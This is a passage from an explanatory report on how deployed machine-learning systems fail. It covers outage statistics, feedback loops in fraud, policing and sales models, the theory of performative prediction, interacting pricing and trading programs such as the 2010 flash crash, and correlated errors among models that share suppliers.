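| Incidents detected automatically | 61.7% | 74% |

Neither list of causes has a category for a model that makes bad predictions. Most of the incidents in the 2025 sample came from the inference engine, the software that loads and runs the model. In most of those, requests took too long or machines ran out of memory or processing power. Even meaningless output can have a physical cause, and Chen and colleagues mention faulty graphics processors that made a language model produce gibberish.

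The two figures for invalid outputs are hard to compare, so the difference between them is not evidence that outputs became more reliable between the two periods. The 14.5% covers incidents classified by their main symptom, whatever the cause, and about a quarter of these were faults in the filters that screen harmful content. The 3%, about five cases, covers only incidents that the researchers attributed to a badly configured model. An incident in which an overloaded engine produced nonsense would count towards the first figure but not the second.

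People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in its other cloud services. False alarms made up 11.0% of the monitors' reports for generative AI and 3.8% elsewhere. Part of this gap probably exists because the generative AI services were newer, with almost half still in development or preview. But Chen and colleagues also found that engineers had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of software, and that users were often the ones who noticed invalid answers. Checking whether an answer makes sense is much harder for a monitor than measuring how long the answer takes.

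Incidents in generative AI also took about 1.7 times as long to bring under control. One symptom could have several causes, as at Cloudflare, and engineers more often had to change configurations or equipment instead of using a quick workaround. Bugs caused 21.5% of the severe incidents, but engineers ended only 7.6% with a code fix, because returning to an earlier version or changing a setting was faster.

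Ranganathan and colleagues found that 96% of the inference incidents affected a single endpoint, the address at which customers reach a particular model. In Cloudflare's outage, by contrast, one file went to every machine. Most severe incidents may not cascade at all, but the 96% figure doesn't show what happened inside customers' own systems when the model stopped responding.

### What incident records leave out

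These studies can't show how often models make harmful decisions, because an incident enters the records only if a monitor or a person notices it. All 156 inference incidents involved an error code, such as one for a server failure or a request that took too long. A prompt but wrong answer would produce no such code. Ranganathan and colleagues also left out less severe incidents, and acknowledge that this may under-represent weaker signals of trouble.

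Unrecorded failures may cost a business that relies on automated decisions as much as recorded ones. If the invented company wrongly blocked every payment for three hours, it would record an outage. If its scores instead rose by a tenth of a standard deviation, it would block about 1,600 more legitimate payments a day. After eleven weeks, these would add up to as many as were wrongly blocked in the three-hour outage. No service would have stopped working, and although staff would notice a longer review queue, they might attribute it to an increase in fraud.

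According to McGlohon, such a failure at a company without safeguards typically begins when bad models go into use or new ones stop arriving. The predictions then get worse, and users eventually lose trust. Sometimes the model's developer notices its quality measures declining and fixes the problem before it affects many users. The incident may then never appear in a list of outages.

Even when companies record such a failure, they may have trouble deciding what it was. *Nothing to Recommend It* (Underwood, 2021) retells a real outage at an unnamed company in disguised form. A model was seriously damaging the business, but staff were unsure of the cause or even when the trouble had started. In the disguised version, also presented in the slides of *ML Outage Fable* (Underwood, 2021), a seller's recommendation model makes strange suggestions and revenue falls. The cause is a supply-chain problem,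 as the model can't recommend products that the seller doesn't have.

Underwood's slides label this outage as not caused by machine learning, which is reasonable because no engineer had made a mistake in the model. But the model's suggestions got worse because the outside world changed, so the outage also counts as a case of distribution shift. Reviewers will attribute more outages to models if they file such cases under machine learning rather than outside causes, and the 30% in Google's review depends on choices of this kind.

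### The outages of November 2026

People can also make the opposite mistake of blaming AI for failures that had other causes. Surfing Complexity's *Incidents in the news*, a post on a blog about software failures, lists nine prominent outages between 12 and 17 November 2026. They affected Microsoft 365, American air traffic control, the software company Workday, Anthropic, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency, Apple and Marriott. Many people online suspected AI. Walker's *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (2026) reports that the US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, suggested that AI systems able to write and change code could be contributing.

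*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government and several of the companies said there was no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. The cluster was also less unusual than it seemed. Walker notes that Downdetector, a website that collects outage reports, received nearly 6 million from the United States in one week, the most in a year. But there had been only three major outages in the previous 30 days, when five is typical.

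The causes that companies have published are mostly familiar. Microsoft (2026) traced its outage to a hidden Windows defect in the servers that connect users to their email. Planned maintenance had reduced the number of available servers, traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved to the remaining ones, and North American demand was at its daily peak. The company could normally have handled all of this, but under the extra load the defect made servers stop responding. Microsoft said that AI and AI agents were not responsible.

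The explanation for the air traffic failure changed over several weeks. On 13 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted takeoffs nationwide for more than four hours after its communications network became unstable at 17 of 22 regional control centres. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, reported that the network's contractor, L3Harris, at first gave no cause. On 30 November, it blamed two incompatible types of router, the devices that direct network traffic. It said that replacing a copper line with fibre had worsened the conflict and flooded the network with messages. A day later, the head of the FAA blamed the faulty installation of a new router, combined with a flaw in a fibre line, according to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). Neither explanation involves an AI model,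 and both identify the same equipment, but L3Harris emphasised the design of the routers while the FAA emphasised the quality of the work.

AI had an indirect role in at least one of the outages. AI tools had recently found serious security flaws in widely used software, including PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. Organisations hurried to patch the flaws before attackers could exploit them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some of the NSA's systems did not restart as expected after this patching.

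The evidence about the banks is weaker. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, quotes a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner who linked that week's banking outages to patches as well. JPMorgan Chase mentioned only a software bug, which a patch may or may not have triggered. Surfing Complexity found explicit reports of patching work only for the NSA.

Banks were under pressure in any case. Forlini reports that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to work alongside 3,000 of its own staff on fixing flaws that an Anthropic model had exposed. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American non-profit, told Forlini, "We don't always have time to fully test every update". Steinhauer expects the number of patches to fall once companies have dealt with the older flaws. Until then, a company that delays a patch to test it also gives attackers more time to use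 the flaw.

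## How a model's actions change the data it learns from

In a feedback loop, a system's actions change the data it later receives or learns from. This can make a model worse even when the software works correctly and customers behave as they always have. Engineers can usually undo a faulty software update by going back to an earlier version, but doing so can't undo a model's past decisions, which have already affected the data that will train the next version.

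### Stripe's second fraud model

Stripe ran into this kind of loop with its own fraud model. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk by Manapat, a manager at the company, describes what happened. Engineers train a model on payments from January to September 2013, test it on payments from October, and start to block every payment that scores above 50. A year later, they repeat the process with the same inputs and the same type of model. The new model does much worse in testing and then in live use.

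The new model could not learn from the payments that looked most like fraud, because the old model had blocked them and nobody knew their outcomes. Fraudsters also change their methods, but Manapat says this was not the reason for such a large decline. Senthil Nathan, another Stripe engineer, says in *Train, Evaluate, Repeat* that new models would "forget" how to detect the kinds of fraud the old model had blocked.

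The invented company's model blocks 5,495 payments a day, 500 of them fraudulent. Suppose the blocked payments are exactly those with both a new device and a new delivery address. About 9% of them are fraudulent, which is above the 5% threshold, so blocking them is right. The next model's decisions depend on how the company records these blocked payments.

| Record of blocked payments | Fraud rate for this pattern in the new data | Next model |
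|---|---|---|
| Left out | No data | Probably treats the pattern like other payments and allows it |
| Marked as legitimate | 0% | Allows the pattern |
| Marked as fraudulent | 100% | Goes on blocking the pattern, even if thieves abandon it |

If the next model allows the pattern, another 500 frauds a day get through, costing £47,500 a day. The company saves about £25,000 a day on wrongful blocks, so its net loss is about £22,500 a day. This lasts for at least a month, until cardholders' reports confirm the first frauds. Engineers then retrain the model on the confirmed frauds and it blocks the pattern, which removes the pattern from the data again. A real model uses many signals and would probably lose only part of its ability to detect the pattern at a time.

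Stripe's remedy was a randomised holdout. If Stripe releases a random 5% of the payments that the model would block, each released payment stands for 20, so it counts 20 times in training. Because the model was less certain about payments near the threshold, Stripe later released them more often than those with very high scores. This made the holdout cheaper but the measurements less steady. A payment with a 1 in 10,000 chance of release counts 10,000 times, so Stripe's estimates of its model's accuracy jumped when a single heavily weighted payment entered or left the 90-day measurement period.

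### Runaway data collection

A system can also reinforce its own mistakes by collecting data mainly where it already expects to find something. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proved this for a simple model of software that uses crime records to decide where to send police patrols.

In one model of police patrols, an officer covers two areas and visits one each day. The aim is to divide patrols in proportion to crime, so the chance of visiting an area equals its share of all recorded crimes. If the officer finds a crime, it goes into that area's record and makes future visits there more likely.

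When both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run division of patrols is random. If the records start with one crime in each area, every division from 0% to 100% is equally likely. When the rates are 10% and 11%, the officer eventually spends all their time in the area with the higher rate, although that area's fair share is only 52%.

Crimes that residents report don't depend on where the officer is, so including them in the data weakens the feedback loop. Under Ensign and colleagues' formula, the first area's long-run share of patrols is 9% if reports have 1% of the weight in the data, 38% if they have 10%, and 46% if they have half. Its fair share is 48%. Some error remains as long as the officer's own findings also count.

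These results come from a simplified model, not from measurements of a police force. But a company that sends its investigators wherever earlier investigations found fraud would have the same kind of loop. Cardholders' complaints and a randomised holdout would each serve the same purpose as residents' reports.

### Stable models and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general mathematical description of these loops. It calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

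Standard machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed distribution, D. Perdomo and colleagues replace this with D(θ), the distribution that results when a company uses the model with parameters θ, the adjustable numbers that define it. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data it produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, where each model is judged on the data it would itself produce. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that the optimal model is much harder to identify. Engineers can check for stability by retraining the model once, but to check for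 optimality they need to know how customers would respond to every alternative model.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between a stable model and an optimal one with a biased coin. An input X is either 1 or −1, the model predicts a probability of ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the coin's original bias and ε is how strongly the prediction influences the outcome. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

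With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, the stable model predicts 62.5% when X is 1, and the outcome occurs 62.5% of the time. The optimal model predicts 66.7%, although the outcome then occurs only 63.3% of the time. The optimal model still has a slightly lower average squared error, because a more extreme prediction makes the outcome more certain. The gap is small here, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) notes that stable models can be far from optimal.

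Both definitions count only the loss the company chooses to measure. A lender's model could be stable and perfectly calibrated and still cause some of the defaults it predicts.

### A sales forecast that affects sales

Suppose an online shop forecasts each product's weekly sales and gives products with higher forecasts a more prominent place on its website. One product would sell μ units a week without this help, and every unit in the forecast adds ε units to actual sales. The shop retrains its model each week on the latest sales, so the forecast follows

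θ(t+1) = μ + εθ(t).

With μ = 10, ε = 0.5 and a first forecast of 10, the forecasts rise from 10 to 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and approach 20. In general, they approach μ/(1 − ε) if ε is between −1 and 1. With ε = 1.1, they grow without limit, from 10 to 21, 33 and 46, and reach 185 after ten weeks. In practice, the growth would stop when the shop ran out of stock or more prominent places.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) calls a loop self-fulfilling if predictions encourage the outcome and self-negating if they prevent it. For example, a navigation app creates a self-negating loop when it sends too many drivers down the fastest road and makes that road slower. In the formula, ε is negative for a self-negating loop. At ε = −0.5, the forecasts alternate above and below 6.7 before settling there. If ε is below −1, the swings grow instead of shrinking.

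When the shop's forecast reaches 20, it is exactly right every week. The sales records don't show that half the sales come from the product's position on the website.

For models with many parameters, Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, the most the distribution can move per unit change in the parameters. The curvature γ measures how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values. A large β means a small change in the data can greatly change the slope of the loss. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. The shop's forecast minimises squared error, for which β and γ are equal, so the condition is that ε is below 1.

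If any of the theorem's assumptions fails, retraining may never converge, but the assumptions can also be stricter than necessary. Perdomo and colleagues used the records of 18,357 people to simulate loan applicants who changed details such as their number of open credit lines to get better scores. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants could change little, but failed to converge when they could change a lot. Updating the model in small steps also converged when applicants could change little, although none of the settings met the theorem's condition for that method.

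### When demand also changes by itself

The shop's product may also become more popular for reasons unrelated to the forecast. If μ rises by δ each week, the stable point rises by δ/(1 − ε) a week. Each retraining multiplies the gap between the forecast and the stable point by ε, and the new drift then adds δ/(1 − ε). The gap settles where these two effects balance, at

lag = δ / (1 − ε)².

Without feedback, the lag is δ, because the forecast relies on last week's sales. Feedback raises the lag to 4δ at ε = 0.5 and 100δ at ε = 0.9. A feedback loop that would be harmless in a steady market can therefore leave a model far behind when the market is changing.

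The shop would notice only part of this lag. Suppose demand grows by one unit a week and has reached μ = 10. The stable point is 20 and the forecast is 16, but actual sales are 18 because the low forecast has held them down. The shop measures an error of 2, which is half of the true lag of 4.

Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, combine the two sources of shift in a general model:

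D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) D(θ) + α_t P_t

In each round t, a share α_t of the data comes from a distribution P_t that the model doesn't affect but that may change for other reasons. If this share never falls below α, retraining can follow the moving stable point as long as (1 − α)ε is below γ/β. The loop with ε = 1.1 would diverge without such outside data, but if half of the shop's sales came from customers who never saw the website, the effective feedback would be only 0.55.

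Lee and Zrnic also bound the total extra loss from always lagging behind the stable point. Their bound grows with the total distance the stable point moves, multiplied by a factor that rises with the strength of the feedback. In the shop's case, the stable point moves δ/(1 − ε) a week and the factor is 1/(1 − ε), so their product is the lag above.

Data that the model does not affect help only if they are fairly steady. Lee and Zrnic tested this in a simulation based on the records of 30,000 credit-card customers, some of whom adjusted their details in response to the model. Raising the share of customers who did not respond reduced the extra loss when those customers stayed the same from round to round, but increased it when they changed at random every round.

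### Thresholds and randomised models

Automated decisions often violate the original convergence condition because a tiny change in the model near a threshold can cause a large change in the data. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) cite a measured example from Wisconsin schools, which give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. The actual graduation rate jumps at that cutoff.

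Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which retraining never settles on a stable model, because none exists. The outcome is 1 if the forecast is below ½ and 0 otherwise, so retraining on the latest outcome makes the forecasts alternate between 0 and 1 forever. The hypothetical fraud model cycles in a similar way. When it blocks a pattern, the pattern disappears from the data, so the retrained model allows it and later blocks it again.

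Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by keeping all past data and choosing at random among the models trained so far. In the same example, the forecasts become 0, 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½, and approach ½. They prove that such a mixture becomes stable however people respond to the models, provided the training method has "no regret". This means its average loss approaches that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. Several common methods have this property for suitable loss functions.

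A stable forecast can still be inaccurate, however. A forecast of ½ is always wrong by ½, because the outcome is either 0 or 1. No forecast can do better in this example, but in others a stable mixture may be much worse than the best possible one. A company that chose among fraud models at random would also treat identical payments differently, and its old data would slow its response to new kinds of fraud.

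The method can also require very many models. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, reduce the number to roughly d × log(1/tolerance), where d is the number of parameters and the tolerance is how far from stable the result may be. They assume a convex loss (bowl-shaped, with no separate dips) but make no assumptions about how people respond. They also prove that when the tolerance is small, no method can do much better in the worst case. If the feedback is weak enough to meet the original condition, or exactly at its limit, the company can average the parameters of these models into one stable model and avoid the randomness.

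For 20 parameters and a tolerance of 0.001, this formula gives about 140 models, ignoring constants, compared with about a million under their earlier bound for convex losses. Releasing even 140 could take years, because a large platform may be able to release only a few dozen models a year, as Farina and Perdomo note. People would also have to keep responding to each model in the same way. The theorem fits fraud models poorly, because they can have thousands of inputs and often consist of decision trees, which don't have a convex loss of this kind.

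### Weakening the loop

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, instead changes the training so that strong feedback no longer causes runaway growth. The theory assumes that part of each outcome, the stable signal, doesn't depend on the model, and that the rest is proportional to the prediction. For the shop, the stable signal is the demand that would exist without any promotion. Training includes a penalty r on large predictions, a form of regularisation, and the forecast then follows

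θ(t+1) = (μ + εθ(t)) / (1 + r).

The forecast settles whenever ε is between −(1 + r) and 1 + r. With μ = 10, ε = 1.1 and r = 0.5, it settles at 25 instead of growing without limit. This is below actual sales of 37.5, but a product with twice the underlying demand gets a forecast twice as high, so the shop can still rank its products correctly.

The ranking can fail if promotion helps some products more than others. Suppose product A would sell 10 units without promotion and has ε = 0.9, while product B would sell 12 and has ε = 0.5. With the same penalty, their forecasts settle at about 17 and 12, so the shop promotes A even though B would sell more without promotion.

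Hardt also shows how to measure a loop's feedback strength, ε, from three consecutive models. If the shop's forecasts without a penalty are 10, 15 and 17.5, the second change is half the first, so ε is 0.5. The shop can then calculate the stable point of 20 and skip the remaining rounds. This works only if nothing else is changing. If demand also grows by one unit a week, the forecasts are 10, 15 and 18.5, and the same calculation gives an ε of 0.7 instead of 0.5.

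### When retraining corrects errors

Many companies retrain their models often, and this usually seems to help. Perdomo and colleagues describe retraining as a natural way for a model and its data to reach a balance. Farina and Perdomo's first result helps explain why common training methods don't cause runaway loops more often.

In *SR-Fraud*, Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026) analyze 16,140 payments, 813 of them fraudulent, sampled from nine weeks at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. Periodically retraining the model, rather than leaving it unchanged, raised the share of blocked payments that were fraudulent and the share of frauds caught, each by about 4 percentage points.

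Retraining helped less with sudden changes. During a burst of 206 similar frauds in week 8, the retrained model caught 9 percentage points more of them than the unchanged one. A language model that compared each payment with the customer's recent history caught 38 points more, without any labelled examples of the attack. These tests replayed past payments, so blocking a payment could not affect later data. They measure how well retraining handles shift from outside causes, but not how it performs when the model's own decisions change its training data.

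Tan and colleagues also tested a different way of learning from mistakes, giving a language model written lessons from past outcomes every week. With GPT-5.4, the share of payments blocked rose from 9% to 41%, which they attribute to overly broad lessons. In live use, such a drift would be hard to correct, because no one would see how the extra blocked payments would have turned out. When the researchers instead turned the lessons into precise rules and checked each rule against confirmed outcomes before using it, the model blocked about 6% of payments.

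Retraining is most likely to correct an error if the company sees what happened after the model's wrong decisions, the model's decisions have little effect on its future training data, and outcomes arrive before conditions change much. The first condition is the most important. Instacart met it in 2020 because its shoppers recorded whether each item was on the shelf. Stripe met it only after it began to let some suspicious payments through.

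Even with complete outcomes, retraining only brings a model's predictions closer to the outcomes the company records. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a recommendation system in which a recommendation raises the chance of a click by 20% and the lack of one lowers it by the same amount. The model starts out unbiased, but retraining it to match the clicks more and more closely moves its predictions away from users' real interests. After about 10,000 rounds, the predictions are about 0.2 too high for one group of users and 0.2 too low for another.

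The online shop has the same difficulty when its forecast of 20 is right every week. It could separate underlying demand from the effect of promotion by placing a few products at random on the website, but it would lose some sales.

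## When several automated systems react to one another

An online shop whose sales forecast affects its own sales can at least examine the whole feedback loop. When a loop passes through another company's software, each company sees only its own half, and a test of either program alone may find nothing wrong.

### A book priced at $23.7 million

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in biologist Michael Eisen's lab looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) reports that there were 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones for more than $1.7 million each. The prices of the new copies rose every day, and Eisen worked out why.

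The two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, both used pricing programs. Once a day, profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, which made it slightly cheaper. A few hours later, bordeebook's program set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen's best guess is that bordeebook didn't have a copy and planned to buy one if a customer ordered it, so its price had to cover that cost.

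Each round of these changes multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. At 26.8% a day, a price rises 28-fold in two weeks. Eisen's figures cover a slightly shorter period, and the more expensive copy cost $2,198,177.95 on the first day, according to *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011), a blog post about the episode. Ten rounds multiply that by about 10.8, to $23.7 million, which matches the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April.

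The next day, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97. If the prices had started at that level, the loop would have taken about 41 rounds, or nearly six weeks, to reach the prices Eisen's laboratory found.

Either rule would have been harmless against a seller with a fixed price. If a rival charged a steady $100, profnath's program would charge $99.83 and bordeebook's $127.06, and neither price would change again. When the two programs react to each other, prices grow without limit only if the product of their multipliers is above 1, and neither seller could calculate that product without knowing the other's rule. Either seller could have stopped the rise by setting a maximum price. Once profnath's price returned to normal, bordeebook's did too, because it was based on profnath's.

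### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main American share indices, already down more than 4%, fell another 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited summary of the official report by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American regulators of share and futures trading.

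At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May, a mutual-fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company used a program that aimed to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the sale took 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size by the company had taken more than five hours, using a mix of manual trading and programs that also considered price and time.

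The rule works only if high volume means plenty of willing buyers. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold more than three or four thousand contracts, were among the first buyers. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44. In those minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, and the selling program responded to the higher volume by selling faster.

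By 2:45, high-frequency traders were passing the same contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. Under the 9% rule, that volume justifies selling about 2,400 more contracts, twelve times the number these traders had added. For a learned model, this would be concept shift, because the same volume now meant something different. Offers to buy fell to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped 1.7% in 15 seconds.

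Other programs spread the fall to the share market. Some firms profit from small gaps between the prices of the futures and the shares, so they bought the cheap futures and sold shares at the same time.

At 2:45:28, software at CME, the exchange that runs E-Mini trading, paused the market for five seconds. Duffy (2010) testified to the US Senate on CME's behalf that the price had just fallen 12.75 points, or about 1.2%, in roughly half a second. During the pause, some of the pressure to sell eased and more buyers appeared. The price then steadied and began to rise.

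The selling program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. It sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, mostly while prices were rising. Its orders alone therefore can't explain the crash, which also depended on how other traders and programs responded to them.

CME Group (2010) urged regulators to require similar brief pauses in other markets. In separate testimony, it pointed out that the futures stopped falling at the pause, while the share market, which had no such mechanism, kept falling. The exchange had an interest in praising its own software, but the official report also concludes that a pause can give people time to think and programs time to reset.

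Pauses by individual firms, by contrast, left some shares with almost no buyers. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programs that stopped trading after a large price move. This was a sensible precaution for each firm, since the prices might have been wrong, but many firms stopped at once. Orders to sell at any price were then matched with "stub quotes", placeholder offers that nobody expects to be used, and some shares sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% above or below the shares' earlier values.

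High-frequency traders received much of the public blame. However, *The Flash Crash*, a study of E-Mini trading records, found that they traded the same way on 6 May as on the three days before, and concluded that they did not cause the crash. This is compatible with the official account. Their programs usually resold what they bought quickly, which was harmless when other buyers were waiting but added to the false signal when there were few.

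The selling program followed a fixed rule, not one learned from data. A learned model could fail in the same way, because on ordinary days it would learn that high volume goes with willing buyers. It might also be harder to correct, because that assumption may be spread across thousands of parameters, while an engineer can read a 9% rule and ask what happens if the volume is misleading.

### Lenders that share a model

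Firms can also fail together without reacting to one another, if they all depend on the same model or data supplier. Suppose each of five lenders wrongly refuses 10% of creditworthy applicants, and anyone refused by one lender applies to the others. If the lenders' errors are independent, all five will refuse about 1 in 100,000 creditworthy applicants, but if they share a model and make identical errors, all five will refuse 1 in 10.

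| Source of the lenders' mistakes | Wrongly refused by each lender | Wrongly refused by all five, per 100,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 1 |
| About half come from a shared data supplier | 10% | about 5,000 |
| All five use the same model and data | 10% | 10,000 |

If the five lenders make mistakes independently, the chance that all of them wrongly refuse an applicant is 0.1 to the fifth power, or 1 in 100,000. A single mistake in a shared model is enough to cause all five refusals. The middle row is most relevant to a lender that built its own model but buys credit records from the same supplier as its rivals. When those records are wrong, the differences between the five models do not protect the applicant.

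No lender could detect this from its own error rate, which is 10% in every row. If a shift doubled that rate to 20%, independent lenders would jointly exclude 32 applicants in 100,000, and lenders with a shared model would exclude 20,000. Even separately built models might not stay independent, because a recession missing from all their training data could skew their predictions in the same direction.

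Fewer creditworthy applicants receive at least one wrongful refusal when lenders share a model (10%) than when lenders make independent mistakes (about 41%). But nearly all of the 41% can borrow from another lender.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure this effect by dividing the rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate that independent mistakes would produce. A value of 1 means no excess, and the shared model in the table scores 10,000. They then trained models to predict several facts about the same people, such as whether they had a job or health insurance. Models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate records from the same source, though the two groups had almost the same average accuracy.

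The results were mixed for shared foundation models, which are general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular tasks. On photographs, the mistakes of models adapted from a shared foundation model overlapped less than those of models trained from scratch. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the foundation model's much broader training data kept the adapted models from learning quirks of the small dataset. A common supplier might therefore make some shared failures less likely.

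### How a more accurate shared model can make decisions worse

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that sharing an algorithm can do harm even without a distribution shift. In their model, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

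Suppose there are three candidates and only one is good. Each firm's own evaluator ranks the good candidate first 50% of the time, and otherwise second or third with equal probability. The algorithm ranks the good candidate first 60% of the time. If both firms use it, they hire its top two candidates, who include the good one 80% of the time.

If both firms use their own evaluators, the first finds the good candidate 50% of the time. When it fails, it has removed a weak candidate, and the second firm, ranking independently, finds the good one 62.5% of the time. Together they find the good candidate about 81% of the time, slightly better than with the algorithm, because a second independent ranking helps more here than the algorithm's extra accuracy.

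Yet each firm gains by switching to the algorithm, whatever the other does. If its rival already uses the algorithm, a firm hires the good candidate 40% of the time by using it too, and 37.5% of the time by keeping its own evaluator. So both switch and end up slightly worse off than if neither had.

The loss in this example is small, and such losses may usually be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the welfare that a related hiring market can lose this way, and concludes that shared algorithms don't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. But that conclusion is about the total quality of hiring, and the people whom every firm turns away could still be seriously harmed.

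### How often models make the same mistakes

In tests, commercial systems have failed on the same cases far more often than they would if their errors were independent. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, examined the results of three commercial systems on each of eleven datasets. On one set of face photographs, the three systems misread the emotion in 28%, 34% and 39% of cases. All three failed on 15.2% of the photographs, compared with about 3.8% if their errors had been independent.

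Some cases are probably harder for every system, though the researchers easily labelled a sample of faces that all three systems had misread in another of the datasets. People's mistakes overlap too. In a comparison on images of skin conditions, dermatologists were more alike than the models in which images they got right and wrong, so replacing people with several models does not always reduce the variety of decisions.

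Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so a firm can't be sure that a model from another supplier will err independently.

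Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms had chosen independently. The 20% is not an error rate, because all the firms had the same job description and would be right to agree that some applicants were unsuitable.

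A later experiment, *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026), examined the stage of training at which such agreement arises. It compared ten language models from ten providers before and after post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and give useful answers. The share of applicants whom all the models rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. The models became better at choosing applicants by their skills, which explains much of the agreement, but they also became 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants. The share rejected by every model ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%, depending on applicants' race, sex and age.

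### Warnings from financial regulators

In these hiring tests, one model's decision doesn't affect the next, but in a financial market, each sale changes the price that every other program receives. Programs can therefore make the same mistake and react to one another's sales at the same time. Several central banks warned about this in November 2026.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI agents could amplify price swings and shortages of ready money when many of them respond to similar information or interact across institutions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised a similar concern about traders who rely on a few models trained on overlapping data. He also warned that agents might move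 customers' deposits faster than banks can respond.

Suppose customers with similar agents hold 20% of a bank's deposits, and the bank can pay out 10% in a day. If these customers read a worrying report and move their money over ten days, the bank pays out 2% a day and has time to raise more cash. If their agents all act within an hour, the bank can't pay them all, even though each agent may have done what its customer wanted.

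In *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry*, a study published by the European Central Bank, Weistroffer (2026) argues that banks and asset managers increasingly use AI from a small number of providers. According to the summary in EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), this can expose them to the same risks even if one uses it to score loans and another to manage investments.

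Surveys can measure the growing reliance on a few providers, but the bank run and the wave of simultaneous selling are hypothetical scenarios. Both assume that agents can act with little supervision, which few financial firms permit so far. In the British regulators' October 2026 survey, only 2% of firms allowed agents broad autonomy. That figure doesn't cover agents that customers might use to manage their own savings.

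Other official warnings about AI concern different dangers. *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (Randall, 2026) reports on three warnings from August 2026 by the international Financial Stability Board, the American brokerage regulator FINRA and Canada's banking regulator. They cited high share valuations, borrowing by small investors and cyberattacks. An AI-related fall in share prices could be severe even if no two firms used the same model.

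### Whether better or more varied systems would dampen shocks

Better systems could reduce these risks. In the mutual-fund company's earlier sale, manual trading and programs that took account of price and time spread a similar number of contracts over five hours instead of 20 minutes. This is limited evidence, because it is only one comparison and the market was under unusual stress on 6 May.

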